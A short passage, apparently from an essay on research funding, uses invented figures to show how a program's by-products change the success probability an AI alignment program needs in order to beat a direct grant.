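An example with invented figures shows how much by-products can matter in the comparison. Suppose the program costs $20 million, the funder expects its by-products to be worth $30 million, and the best direct grant of the same size would be worth $40 million. If solving alignment is worth $10 billion to the funder, the program needs a 0.1 percent chance of success to make up the difference. Without any by-products, it would need 0.4 percent. If AI companies would soon develop most of the by-products anyway, so that the program adds only $5 million in by-product value,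 it would need 0.35 percent.
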